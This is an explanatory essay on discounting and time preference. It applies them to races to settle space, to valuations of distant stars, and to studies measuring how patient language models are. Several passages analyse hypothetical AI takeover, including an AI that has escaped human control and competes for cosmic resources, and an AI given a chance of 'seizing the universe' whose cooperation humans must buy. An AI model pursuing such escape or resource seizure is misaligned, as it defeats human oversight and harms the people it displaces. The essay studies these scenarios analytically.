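# Time preferences of AI systems and AI-empowered actors, and races to settle space

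## What are time preferences, and what do they have to do with settling space?

Time preference is how much less (or more) an actor values a good merely because it comes later. The idea comes from economics, where it helps explain why people save, borrow and invest. It matters for settling space because nearly all the matter and energy that anyone could ever use is very far away. Even at the speed of light, a trip to the nearest stars would take more than four years, and a trip to most of the reachable galaxies would take billions. An actor who cares only about the next few decades therefore has no use for those galaxies, while one who cares equally about all times might want them more than anything on Earth.

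Advances in artificial intelligence have made this question more practical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade. It expects the challenges that follow to include "races to grab offworld resources". Competitors in such a race would send probes, uncrewed craft that can build industry and more probes where they land.

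### Discount rates and where they come from

Economists measure patience by the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an actor marks down later goods, with lower rates meaning more patience. The discount factor is the fraction of present value that a good keeps after a given delay, so a factor of 1 means no markdown. At a constant rate *r*, the factor after *t* years is 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*.

An actor with a discount rate of 1% a year values 100 units of anything due in 50 years at about 61 units today. At 5% a year, the actor values them at about 8.7 units. The first value is seven times the second, and this ratio grows with every further year of delay.

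Two actors can have the same discount rate for different reasons. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and reserves "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed satisfaction. Philosophers often call the latter *pure* time preference. The rest is instrumental discounting, which means valuing later goods less because of factors such as risk or growth, not because they come later. A merchant who wants cash today because the debtor may go bankrupt is discounting instrumentally.

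A standard formula separates the parts. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, trace it to a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here δ is pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of the economy, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If growth is 2% and η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% even with no pure time preference, because later people will be richer and extra consumption will be worth less to them. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", but he also wrote of the distant time when the world will cool and everything will die that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

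Extinction risk affects discounting in a similar way. Beard and Kaczmarek note that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction and used it as the whole of δ, although it is an instrumental reason to discount. This risk accumulates, so the chance of humanity surviving a century is about 90%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37%.

The distinction matters here because instrumental reasons can go away. An AI system that cares equally about all dates, but expects its developers to shut it down next month, will behave as if it were impatient. If that threat is removed, it will behave patiently, whereas an actor with a high pure time preference will stay impatient however safe it is.

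The formula for the discount factor above assumes a constant rate, which economists call exponential discounting. Under exponential discounting, delaying two rewards by the same amount of time never changes which one the actor prefers. People's preferences often do change in such cases. For example, some people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. When the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would match $15 now, the median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Discounting at a declining rate like this is called hyperbolic discounting. One common version of the discount factor is 1/(1 + *at*), where *a* sets how steeply the factor falls at first.

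A hyperbolic discounter can be very impatient about this week and still give real weight to the year 10,000. It may also keep postponing an expensive long-term project, because starting next year looks good until next year arrives. But when Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no sign that people's discount rates kept falling as delays grew. The evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans therefore comes mostly from short delays, and nobody has run an experiment with a delay of a thousand years.

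### Patience is not appetite

How soon an actor wants things is separate from how much it wants. Twice the resources are always twice as good for an actor with linear values, but extra resources soon add little for one with satiable values.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), also from Forethought, works through both cases. If an AI values paperclips linearly and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to buy its cooperation. Suppose the AI instead has the utility function *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is its wealth in dollars. Its utility can never rise above 1, and the first $394 already brings it to 0.98, so it would accept a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of everything. This function doesn't involve time, so to convert the $394 into a wage, the paper separately assumes that the AI discounts future payments at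 10% a year, which gives about ten cents a day. How much an actor wants and how heavily it discounts the future can therefore vary independently.

| | Linear values | Satiable values |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | As much of the universe as possible, however late it arrives. Example: an AI that wants the most paperclips ever made, no matter when. | A modest holding that lasts, with distant resources as a reserve. Example: a foundation that wants one city to flourish for as long as stars burn. |
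| **Impatient** | As much as possible soon, so mainly the solar system, and the stars only if they pay back quickly. Example: a company that wants the largest possible output this decade. | Enough, soon, and close to home. Example: a ruler who wants luxury and safety for one lifetime. |

Even the satiable actors in the right-hand column may want to settle much of space. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that once one self-copying probe can settle galaxy after galaxy, further resources take almost no effort to acquire, so even a tiny benefit would justify taking them. An AI that cared only about one small region of space could still harvest the rest of the cosmos to build defences for it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use any surplus to keep checking that it had made 32. The argument assumes that the actor gives up nothing it cares about by expanding,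 so it is weaker if the actor would have to fight rivals or has something better to do.

An actor with several wants belongs in the right-hand column only if *all* of them can be fully satisfied. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a person whose need for oxygen is easy to fill but whose wish to improve the world is not, which makes the person insatiable overall.

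### The size of the prize, and how long it takes to reach

Nothing can travel faster than light, so the distance to a destination sets a minimum travel time. The table gives travel times, as measured on Earth, for a craft moving at close to the speed of light.

| Destination | Distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune, the outermost planet | 4 light hours | Hours |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.2 light years | Just over 4 years |
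| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 light years | 100,000 years |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years |
| The nearer half of all reachable galaxies | Up to 13 billion light years | Up to 30 billion years |
| The edge of the reachable universe | 16.5 billion light years | A craft only ever approaches it |

The last two rows come from Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so a traveller's destination recedes during the journey. Even light sent now will never reach galaxies that are currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside that limit, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe. Travellers near light speed could reach 90% of the galaxies inside the limit within 60 billion years and 99% within 100 billion.

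Slower craft would take much longer. According to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), the trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 100,000 years at the speed of present spacecraft, while tiny laser-driven sails at a fifth of light speed might take decades. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that a probe at 1% of light speed needs ten million years to cross the galaxy. Speed also affects how much matter can ever be reached. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so in Ord's calculation a top speed of 10% of light speed brings only a thousandth as much matter within reach as light speed would.

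Almost all the energy output of the reachable universe comes from distant galaxies. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts. Ord estimates that the Milky Way's output is 100 billion times that, and that the reachable universe's output is a billion times the Milky Way's. If an actor's values are linear in resources and it doesn't discount the future, our galaxy holds a billionth of the value it could gain.

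Travellers aboard a fast ship would experience far less time than the table shows. Reiss (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, repeats Carl Sagan's result that a ship accelerating steadily at one Earth gravity would reach the centre of the galaxy in 21 years of ship time, and Andromeda in 28. An investor who stays behind would still have to wait the full time. In a half-serious paper on interstellar trade, the economist Paul Krugman (2010) argued that interest should be calculated by the planet's clock, because the trader could have put the same money into a bond there, as McCray (2013) recounts in *Paul Krugman...space colonist?*. But an actor that travels with the probe and minds only the waiting it experiences would be less deterred by a long trip, and software could avoid experiencing the wait by switching itself off until arrival.

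The universe itself gives very little reason to hurry. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years loses 0.02% and a delay of 100 million years loses 2%. The loss becomes large only at around a billion years, when it reaches about 20%. Ord estimates that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it made the ships faster by even one part in five billion.

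### Why unowned resources invite a race

If there is so little other reason to hurry, the obvious cause of a race is the presence of rivals. An expansion race is a competition in which unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first.

Suppose a star system is worth 100 to whoever settles it. A probe costs 30 today, and a better design will cost 10 in a century. Ignoring discounting, an owner with a secure claim waits and nets 90 instead of 70. If no one has a secure claim, whoever waits may find the system taken and net nothing, so launching now looks better. A rival has the same incentive. If both launch now, they spend a total of 60 to settle a system worth 100, and one of them gets nothing in return.

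For this to happen, those who arrive first must also be able to keep what they find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they could, because star systems seem easier to defend than to attack, so the first division of the stars could be permanent. This is a guess, since it depends on weapons that nobody has built. If latecomers could evict settlers, actors would do better to build weapons than to hurry. Energy seems unlikely to be much of a barrier to joining the race, since the paper calculates that the minimum needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. The paper also says that international agreements, made far enough ahead, could replace the scramble with something more cooperative.

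### Who would be racing

Two kinds of actor could take part. One is an AI system with its own goals that has escaped human control. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, high intelligence does not by itself make a system patient or impatient. He also argues that resources are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals have a common reason to acquire them.

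The other kind is the AI-empowered actor, meaning a person, company or state that can do far more because AI systems work for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would no longer need human supporters, and how a company with a brief technical lead could turn it into lasting dominance. Training shapes an AI system's patience, while mortality, elections and shareholders shape that of the people and institutions it might serve.

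### The simple claim

The frontier is the moving boundary between settled and unclaimed space. One simple hypothesis is that patient actors race for the frontier, while impatient ones fight over what is nearby. Both parts of this hypothesis depend on assumptions that may be false.

The first half assumes that the patient actor also wants a lot of resources and has rivals. Without rivals, the patient actor is the one best able to wait for better ships. The second half assumes that distant resources are worthless to the impatient, and Bostrom offers evidence on both sides. He allows that a very high discount rate might keep even an unopposed superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) from developing the technology for expansion. But discounting gives less weight to the resources a future launch would use, as well as to those it would gain. An actor that finds one hop to a neighbouring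 star worthwhile has the same reason to make the next hop from there, and could end up crossing the galaxy without ever caring about the far future. The second half also assumes that impatient actors would fight for nearby resources, when they might instead trade for them, offering claims to distant galaxies that they hardly value.

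## How much is a distant star or galaxy worth to an actor that discounts the future?

Suppose an actor sends probes in every direction at a steady speed, and the probes settle every star they reach. Each year they reach more new stars than the year before, but the actor also has to wait longer for those stars. The value of distant stars today depends on which effect is stronger.

### Why discounting eventually beats expansion

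After *t* years, probes moving at speed *v* have settled a sphere with a radius of *vt* and a volume of (4/3)π*v*³*t*³. The volume grows with the cube of time, so doubling the time gives eight times as many stars. But the sphere's percentage growth keeps slowing, from about 3% a year after 100 years to 0.3% a year after 1,000. An actor with a constant discount rate takes off the same percentage every year, so the discount rate eventually exceeds the growth rate, however low the discount rate is. At a discount rate of 1% a year, this happens after 300 years.

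*Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this argument to conclude that anyone who maximises discounted value need not consider expanding beyond Earth. It models settlers spreading at light speed from the centre of the Milky Way, treated as a flat disc of 100 billion stars. The discount rate is based on investment returns of roughly 7% a year, which double money about every ten years. By the post's calculation, everything after the first ten years contributes 3.3% of the total value.

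A commenter, Dreaded_Anomaly, worked through the same formula and correctly found the reverse, that 3.3% of the value comes in the first ten years and about 97% comes later. But the post's broader point holds on a longer timescale, since only about 3% of the value comes after the first century.

In other replies, commenters disputed the post's 7% discount rate. Investors value later money less partly because money they have now could earn a return in the meantime, which is instrumental discounting. One commenter pointed out that this reason applies only while there are opportunities to invest. Another noted that exponential returns can't last forever because physics limits growth. The limit on expansion that the post relies on therefore also undermines its discount rate. If an economy can grow only as fast as the region it has settled, its growth rate falls towards zero. The part of the discount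 rate that comes from growth falls with it, leaving only the parts that come from risk and pure time preference.

The post defends a constant discount rate because other kinds of discounting can make an actor reverse its preferences as time passes. Such reversals are a real problem, but they don't show that the rate has to be high, since an actor with a constant rate of zero is also consistent.

### What the nearby stars are worth

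To put numbers on this, count each star as one Sun, so that owning any star from the day of arrival is as good as owning the Sun from that day. If there are *n* stars per cubic light year, the probes reach 4π*nv*³*t*² new stars per year after *t* years. Multiplying by the discount factor and adding up all the years gives the present value of the whole expansion:

∫₀^∞ 4π*nv*³*t*² e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 8π*nv*³/*r*³

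The factor e^(−*rt*) is the continuous version of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, and the two are almost equal at low rates. The total value is proportional to the cube of speed divided by the cube of the discount rate, so halving the rate raises the value eightfold, just as doubling the speed would. The stars reached in a given year are together worth most 2/*r* years after launch. Until then, the number of new stars reached each year grows faster than the discount factor falls, and afterwards it grows more slowly.

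The table gives present values in Suns and assumes 0.004 stars per cubic light year, a reasonable density for the Sun's neighbourhood. As a rough check, *Interstellar trade is possible* (2017), a post on the blog ToughSF, counts 36 stars within 12 light years, a density of 0.005. The slower probes leave only after a 50-year build-up, which multiplies their value by e^(−50*r*).

| Discount rate | Light speed, launching now | A tenth of light speed, launching in 50 years | Most valuable arrivals |
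|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 61 | 200 years after launch |
| 2% | 12,600 | 4.6 | 100 years after launch |
| 3% | 3,700 | 0.8 | 67 years after launch |
| 5% | 800 | 0.07 | 40 years after launch |

These figures assume linear values, no rivals, no lost probes and no stops to build new ones. Stops would matter a lot, since halving the average speed cuts the value to an eighth. Most nearby stars are also much dimmer than the Sun, so counting each as one Sun overstates their value. At high discount rates and low speeds, the formula overstates the value somewhat because there are no other stars within four light years of the Sun. At very low rates, it overstates the value because the sphere outgrows the thickness of the Milky Way's disc, and there are few stars to settle beyond the disc.

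A star worth less than one Sun to an actor may still be worth much more than the resources needed to reach it. Take an actor that discounts at 10% a year and could reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, in 92 years, including the build-up. If it counts Proxima as one Sun, the star is worth about 0.0001 Suns today. At that discount rate, owning the Sun forever is worth ten years of its output, so Proxima is worth about nine hours of the Sun's output. Humanity, which uses about 12 trillion watts by Ord's figures, would need more than 30 billion years to use that much energy. An actor with linear values would therefore still have a reason to go if its probes took few resources to build and launch.

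The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so at a discount rate of 1% a year, its discount factor is a decimal point followed by more than 10,000 zeros. Andromeda may hold a trillion stars, but multiplying by a trillion removes only twelve of those zeros. Andromeda would be worth as much as one Sun today only if the discount rate were about 0.001% a year or lower.

A mildly impatient actor therefore still has a motive to reach nearby stars, but not other galaxies. Impatient settlers could still spread across the Milky Way in short hops, but no actor discounting at 1% would find the single long hop to Andromeda worthwhile.

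### Hyperbolic and uncertain discount rates

With the hyperbolic discount factor 1/(1 + *at*), distant stars are instead worth more in total than nearby ones. The number of new stars reached per year grows with the square of time, while the discount factor falls only in proportion to time, so each year's new stars are worth more than the previous year's until there are no more to reach. Setting *a* to 0.1 halves the value of a good received in ten years, about the same as a constant discount rate of 7% would. Yet Andromeda keeps 1/250,000 of its value, so its trillion stars are worth four million Suns today.

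A hyperbolic discounter may keep postponing the launch, but it has to launch only once, because self-copying probes no longer depend on its later choices. A commenter on LessWrong predicts that people would want to bind future generations in this way if they could, and would choose a policy that favours their own generation and is much more patient afterwards.

Uncertainty about the right rate has a similar effect. *Caring about the Distant Future* (Cowen 2007) borrows an example from Richard Posner in which the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar due in a century is worth 36.9 cents at 1% and 0.76 cents at 5%. Nearly all of the average present value comes from the lower rate, whose share grows with the delay. For the light-speed expansion in the table, the average is about 51,000 Suns, the same as at a constant rate of 1.26%. An actor that gave a one-in-a-billion chance to a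 rate of zero would value Andromeda's trillion stars at 1,000 Suns.

Cowen adds that disagreement about discount rates works much like uncertainty about them. If a company or state gives equal weight to the views of members with different rates, it could then behave more like its most patient members the further ahead it looks.

### Satiable values and goods that must come home

An actor with satiable values gains little from a large expansion even if it discounts slowly. Suppose its satisfaction from owning *w* Suns is 1 − e^(−*w*). Our Sun alone gives it 0.63 out of a possible 1, and five more stars like it would bring that to 0.998. The expansion worth 100,000 Suns to an actor with linear values could raise this actor's satisfaction by at most 58%.

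Satiable values are easily mistaken for impatience. One commenter on the LessWrong post doesn't mind whether happy people in distant galaxies live five years from now or a billion, but cares about their number only up to a point. The difference would show if physics turned out to allow endless exponential growth, for example through the creation of new universes. An actor with linear values and a discount rate below the growth rate would then care about almost nothing except that growth, whereas the commenter's priorities would not change much.

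The value also falls if the actor cares only about what it can bring home. If light-speed probes send back information at light speed, the wait doubles. At a discount rate of 1% a year, this cuts the value from 100,000 Suns to about 12,600, even if the information is as useful as the star itself. For probes at a tenth of light speed, the radio signal adds little to the delay, and the value falls only from 61 Suns to 46. If the actor wants physical cargo returned at that same speed, the value falls to about 8 Suns.

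The expansion of space limits how far even a patient actor can send something and get it back. Ord calculates that nothing sent today can go more than half the distance to the edge of the reachable universe and still return, so round trips are possible within only an eighth of the reachable volume. Bringing back matter is harder still, because moving it uses fuel. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that a civilisation hauling matter back to its home supercluster (a large group of galaxy clusters) would end up with 7.7% of all the mass it could reach, with the rest lost as fuel. That would still be about 2,700 times the mass it started with, though the estimate assumes that it can use thin gas and dark matter as fuel.

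### Fast minds and moving clocks

A digital mind might think 1,000 times faster than a human. If it discounts at 1% per year of its own experience, a good delayed by one calendar year keeps only about 1/20,000 of its value. A six-month trip to Mars would feel like 500 years to the mind, and the cargo would keep 0.7% of its value. The nearest star, even if reached at light speed, would be worth less than a billionth of a billionth as much as the Sun. The mind would have to discount at 0.001% per subjective year to value the stars as a human with a 1% annual rate does.

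But a mind that thinks faster need not discount the future faster. If it discounts because someone might destroy it, the rate depends on how likely that is per calendar year, and thinking faster raises the rate only if it also makes the world more dangerous. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that software could slow itself down or hibernate, so that even an actor with some time preference would find it rational to skip ahead to a very large reward. A LessWrong reply to the post similarly argues that the discounter should freeze itself while others settle space. Either plan works only if the actor trusts whoever stays active in the meantime.

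Travel near the speed of light also shortens the time that a passenger experiences. On the ship that Reiss described, which accelerates constantly at one Earth gravity, the trip to Andromeda takes 28 years of ship time. A passenger who discounts at 1% per year of experience would discount the galaxy's value by only about a quarter.

Relativity poses a deeper puzzle for actors that discount by date. Cowen imagines astronauts who leave at nearly light speed and return to Earth millions of years later, having barely aged. Anyone who discounts by Earth's calendar would give their safe landing no weight, and so might not supply the fuel for it. Distant events also have no single correct date. Two observers who pass each other at 30 kilometres per second, the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, disagree by about 250 years over the date of an event in Andromeda. If both discount at 1% a year,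 one values the event about twelve times as much as the other.

One possible fix is to discount by proper time, a measure of the separation between two events that is the same for all observers. With time *t* in years and distance *d* in light years, proper time is √(*t*² − *d*²). Polaris is 440 light years away, so an event there 440 years from now has a proper time of zero. *Moral relativity*, a tongue-in-cheek post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out the odd result that even a very impatient actor should care about that event as much as about events on Earth today.

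Discounting by proper time preserves less value for an actor that wants to own Polaris and not just reach it. One year after a light-speed arrival, the proper time since departure is already 30 years, and 50 years after arrival it is 216 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, goods produced 50 years after arrival keep about 12% of their value, compared with 0.8% if discounted by Earth's calendar.

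In practice an actor can use one clock consistently, as Krugman did when he calculated interest by the planet's clock. The choice of clock is arbitrary for an actor with pure time preference, but less so for one that discounts because of risk, because that actor can add up the dangers each probe faces along its route.

### Would a patient actor with no rival hurry?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom gave the best-known argument that delaying space settlement wastes a great deal. Stars give off unused energy that could support an enormous number of lives, and he estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. He still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed, because the resources will last for billions of years. Even a long delay would lose only a small share of them, while extinction would lose everything.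 By his estimate, someone who wants to maximize total happiness should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that an average star loses only about 0.07% of its mass by shining over its whole lifetime. A civilisation that could turn any matter into energy would therefore lose very little by leaving the stars to burn for a while.

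Each year of waiting also puts one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, because the universe is expanding. Ord finds that this share is about the same for any travel speed above 2% of light speed, so having slower ships is no extra reason to rush. A fleet that is 1% faster can reach about 3% more matter, which makes up for roughly 150 million years of losses. An actor with no rival could therefore delay launch for as long as its engines were still getting noticeably better. But after about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own group would remain within reach.

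Extinction risk is a better reason to hurry than cosmic expansion. Stern assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which is five million times the yearly loss from expansion. Ord notes that independent settlements around many stars would make a civilisation much harder to destroy. If a few early settlements would remove most of the risk, a patient actor should found them quickly and could then settle the rest more slowly.

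Ord also warns that over billions of years, the settlers' values could drift until they no longer pursue the founders' aims. A patient actor might therefore delay large-scale expansion until it knew how to prevent this, as long as no rival could claim the galaxies first.

### Saving resources for a colder universe

A patient actor might also claim resources early but use them late. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we may see no aliens because advanced civilisations expanded long ago and are now waiting for the universe to cool. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

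The reason to wait is that computing can take less energy when the surroundings are colder. Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Even a nearly perfect computer has to erase bits to correct its errors. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its final temperature of roughly 10^−30 degrees. The same energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth used then would power more computation than the whole observable universe would if used today. Waiting any longer would gain the sleepers nothing, so they would have a reason to wake up.

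The total gain from waiting is huge, but the yearly gain is tiny. In the long run, cosmic distances double every 12 billion years and the background temperature halves in the same time, so waiting yields a gain of about one part in 17 billion a year. An actor should use its energy now if it discounts by calendar time at a higher rate than that, or if its yearly risk of losing its stockpile is higher. Hibernation makes the wait easier for an impatient actor but doesn't protect its stockpile from theft, which is why the hypothesis assumes that civilisations can hold their territory against others. Galaxies become unreachable at a faster rate than the gain from waiting, so it makes sense for an actor that wants them to expand first and hibernate afterwards.

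Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument misidentifies the scarce resource. To erase a bit, a computer has to move disorder somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the disorder must go into the background radiation, whose temperature determines how much energy the erasure takes. But today's universe is full of things not in equilibrium, such as hot matter near cold matter, and these can absorb disorder too. An engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasure and deposit the disorder in the colder body. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, and waiting for the background radiation to cool doesn't increase it.

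On this view, a civilisation gains by waiting only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used it up, leaving everything it owns at a single temperature. Until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to expand. A civilisation can use even cold, inert matter by building it into containers that trap some of today's background radiation. As the sky cools, the civilisation can trap colder radiation in new containers and run engines on the temperature difference.

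The reply seems right about the present universe, and Sandberg confirmed that it summarises the original argument fairly. Bennett and colleagues are less sure about the distant future, but they doubt that waiting would still be an advantage in a more realistic model of the cosmos. The two accounts differ on when to use resources, but in both an ambitious civilisation takes control of them first.

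## How patient are AI systems, and what would make later ones more or less patient?

The stars that light-speed probes could settle are worth about 100,000 Suns to an actor that discounts at 1% a year, but only 800 to one that discounts at 5%. Knowing an AI system's discount rate would therefore help predict how much it would care about them. Researchers have tried to measure this rate in language models, AI systems that learn to write by predicting human text. Most of the tests come from psychology and offer a choice between less money now and more money later.

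### What the tests have found

The earliest models looked extremely impatient. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), Goli and Singh estimated that GPT's choices implied a discount rate of roughly 170% to 220% a year, so a dollar due in a year was worth about a third of a dollar now. The rate was higher in languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark the future. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested several models on sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. All the models discounted more steeply than people do.

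Newer models look much more patient. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests, Sara Fish and colleagues asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options half the time. The interest rates that best fit the choices ranged from 3.8% to 11.4% a year. Almost all the models chose fairly consistently, and telling them the user's name made hardly any difference.

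The table shows what some of these rates would imply for the light-speed expansion in the previous section if they were the models' own discount rates.

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Value of the expansion, in Suns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 1,800 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 850 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 680 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 330 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 68 |

The highest rate is three times the lowest, which makes the stars worth 27 times less.

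A single yearly discount rate may be the wrong summary, however. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve closely and a constant rate poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, but this trend excludes models whose answers produced no consistent curve.

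Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) got opposite results from two methods in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They first gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and fitted the hyperbolic discount factor 1/(1 + *kt*), with *t* in days. Two small Qwen models from Alibaba, a Claude model and a Gemini model all had a *k* between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people. At those rates, a payment loses half its value after a delay of 400 to 625 days for the models and 77 days for people.

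The researchers then changed the later sum in each question until the model switched its answer. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had an average *k* of 0.076 by this method, 30 times its questionnaire result and about six times the human figure. A few extreme answers inflate the average, but the median was still 0.018. The larger Qwen3-8B had a switching point in only eight of the 27 questions. When Qwen3-4B had to write out its reasoning first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, on the grounds that it could use the money at once.

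Other studies found preferences that hardly count as discounting. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Qwen3-4B required *less* extra money for longer delays. Qwen3-8B required more, as one would expect, but discounted only weakly over short delays. Letting models reason before answering made them more consistent on other tests of rational choice, so Qwen3-4B's unusual response to delays isn't just a general lack of logic.

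*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested how small a payment in one week had to be before 12 models would choose 20 cents in four weeks instead. Some models gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model were so scattered that the researchers compare them to random numbers. The researchers also told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini responded nearly as strongly as the test allowed, and GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to think of the future. The test could also detect only a narrow range of patience. Its most patient score was a discount factor of 0.95 over the three-week delay, and if the same discount applied every three weeks, a good would lose more than half its value in a year.

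The strongest models in these studies seem to have a steadier preference for waiting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment more than 90% of the time whichever option was presented first, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 83% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, always chose the ten-year payment when it was presented second, but only 23% of the time when it was presented first.

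### Why choices about money say little about the stars

Money received sooner can earn interest, which is an instrumental reason to discount later payments. In *EconEvals*, 14 of the 16 models had implied discount rates between 3.8% and 7.5%, close to ordinary returns on savings and investments. These models may have just learned typical rates of return. If so, they may have no pure time preference, and their answers don't rule out that they would wait a billion years for a galaxy.

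*Why wait?* (2026), which compares explanations of discounting from biology, economics and machine learning, argues more generally that every decision to wait depends on both how fast the reward grows and how fast its value falls with delay. Researchers who treat discounting as a fixed trait when they test an agent can therefore mistake its expectations about growth for impatience.

A model's answers also depend on its role. In *EconEvals*, models chose for a user, so their answers are closer to financial advice than to statements of their own preferences. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster.

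Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, found even larger effects in a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. They ran it 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had to decide at each of 20 steps whether to eat or wait. The model waited to the end in about 76% of the runs. Telling it that it was a child instead of an adult multiplied its odds of eating at each step by 66. When the prompt gave no age and no craving for sweets, the model waited to the end in nearly every run. Most of the impatience in this experiment therefore came from the characters the researchers had written.

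Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers as much as a change of character. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five recent models what payment would make up for a one-hour delay to a user's appointment, and repeated the question for users from 193 countries. With two wordings, Mistral-Large-3's average answers for different continents ranged from about $9 to $18. With a third wording, meant to be equivalent, it gave $25, the highest amount on offer, for every country. This test measures how models value a user's time, not how they discount the future, but it shows that results from a single wording are unreliable.

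A model also doesn't receive the money or wait out the delay it chooses. In the marshmallow test, the "minutes" were lines of text telling the model that another minute had passed. The reasoning a model writes down may not explain its choice either. In one of the tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days. When the later sum rose to $925, it wrote almost the same argument for taking the money today, then chose to wait. Similar doubts apply to people. *Why wait?* notes that people's measured discount rates only weakly predict what they do outside the laboratory. Better evidence would come from AI agents that control real resources for months and can either spend or invest them.

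Even perfectly reliable answers would not settle how patient an AI is about the far future, because the result depends on which curve one extends. GPT-5's constant rate of 4.9% can be compared with the hyperbolic curve from Qwen3-4B's questionnaire, which asks about delays of months. Over five years, GPT-5 looks far more patient, since a good keeps 78% of its value at GPT-5's rate and only 18% on Qwen's curve. Over the 2.5 million years it takes to reach Andromeda, the order reverses. On Qwen's curve, Andromeda's trillion stars are worth about as much as 440,000 Suns today. At GPT-5's rate, the discount factor has more than 50,000 zeros after the decimal point.

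### Discount factors and episodes in training

How developers train AI systems may be a better guide to the patience of later systems than current systems' answers are. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to more reward. The designer chooses a discount factor, γ (gamma), so a reward *n* steps away counts for γ^*n* of its full value.

Suppose that a system runs a small factory. It can sell one unit at every step, starting now, or it can spend 100 steps building machines and then sell three units at every step forever. The two plans are worth:

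- Sell now: 1/(1 − γ)
- Build first: 3γ^100/(1 − γ)

If the per-step discount factor γ is 0.99, training rewards investment, because building first is worth about 110 and selling now is worth 100. Lowering γ by one percentage point, to 0.98, reverses the ranking, with building first worth only 20 and selling now worth 50.

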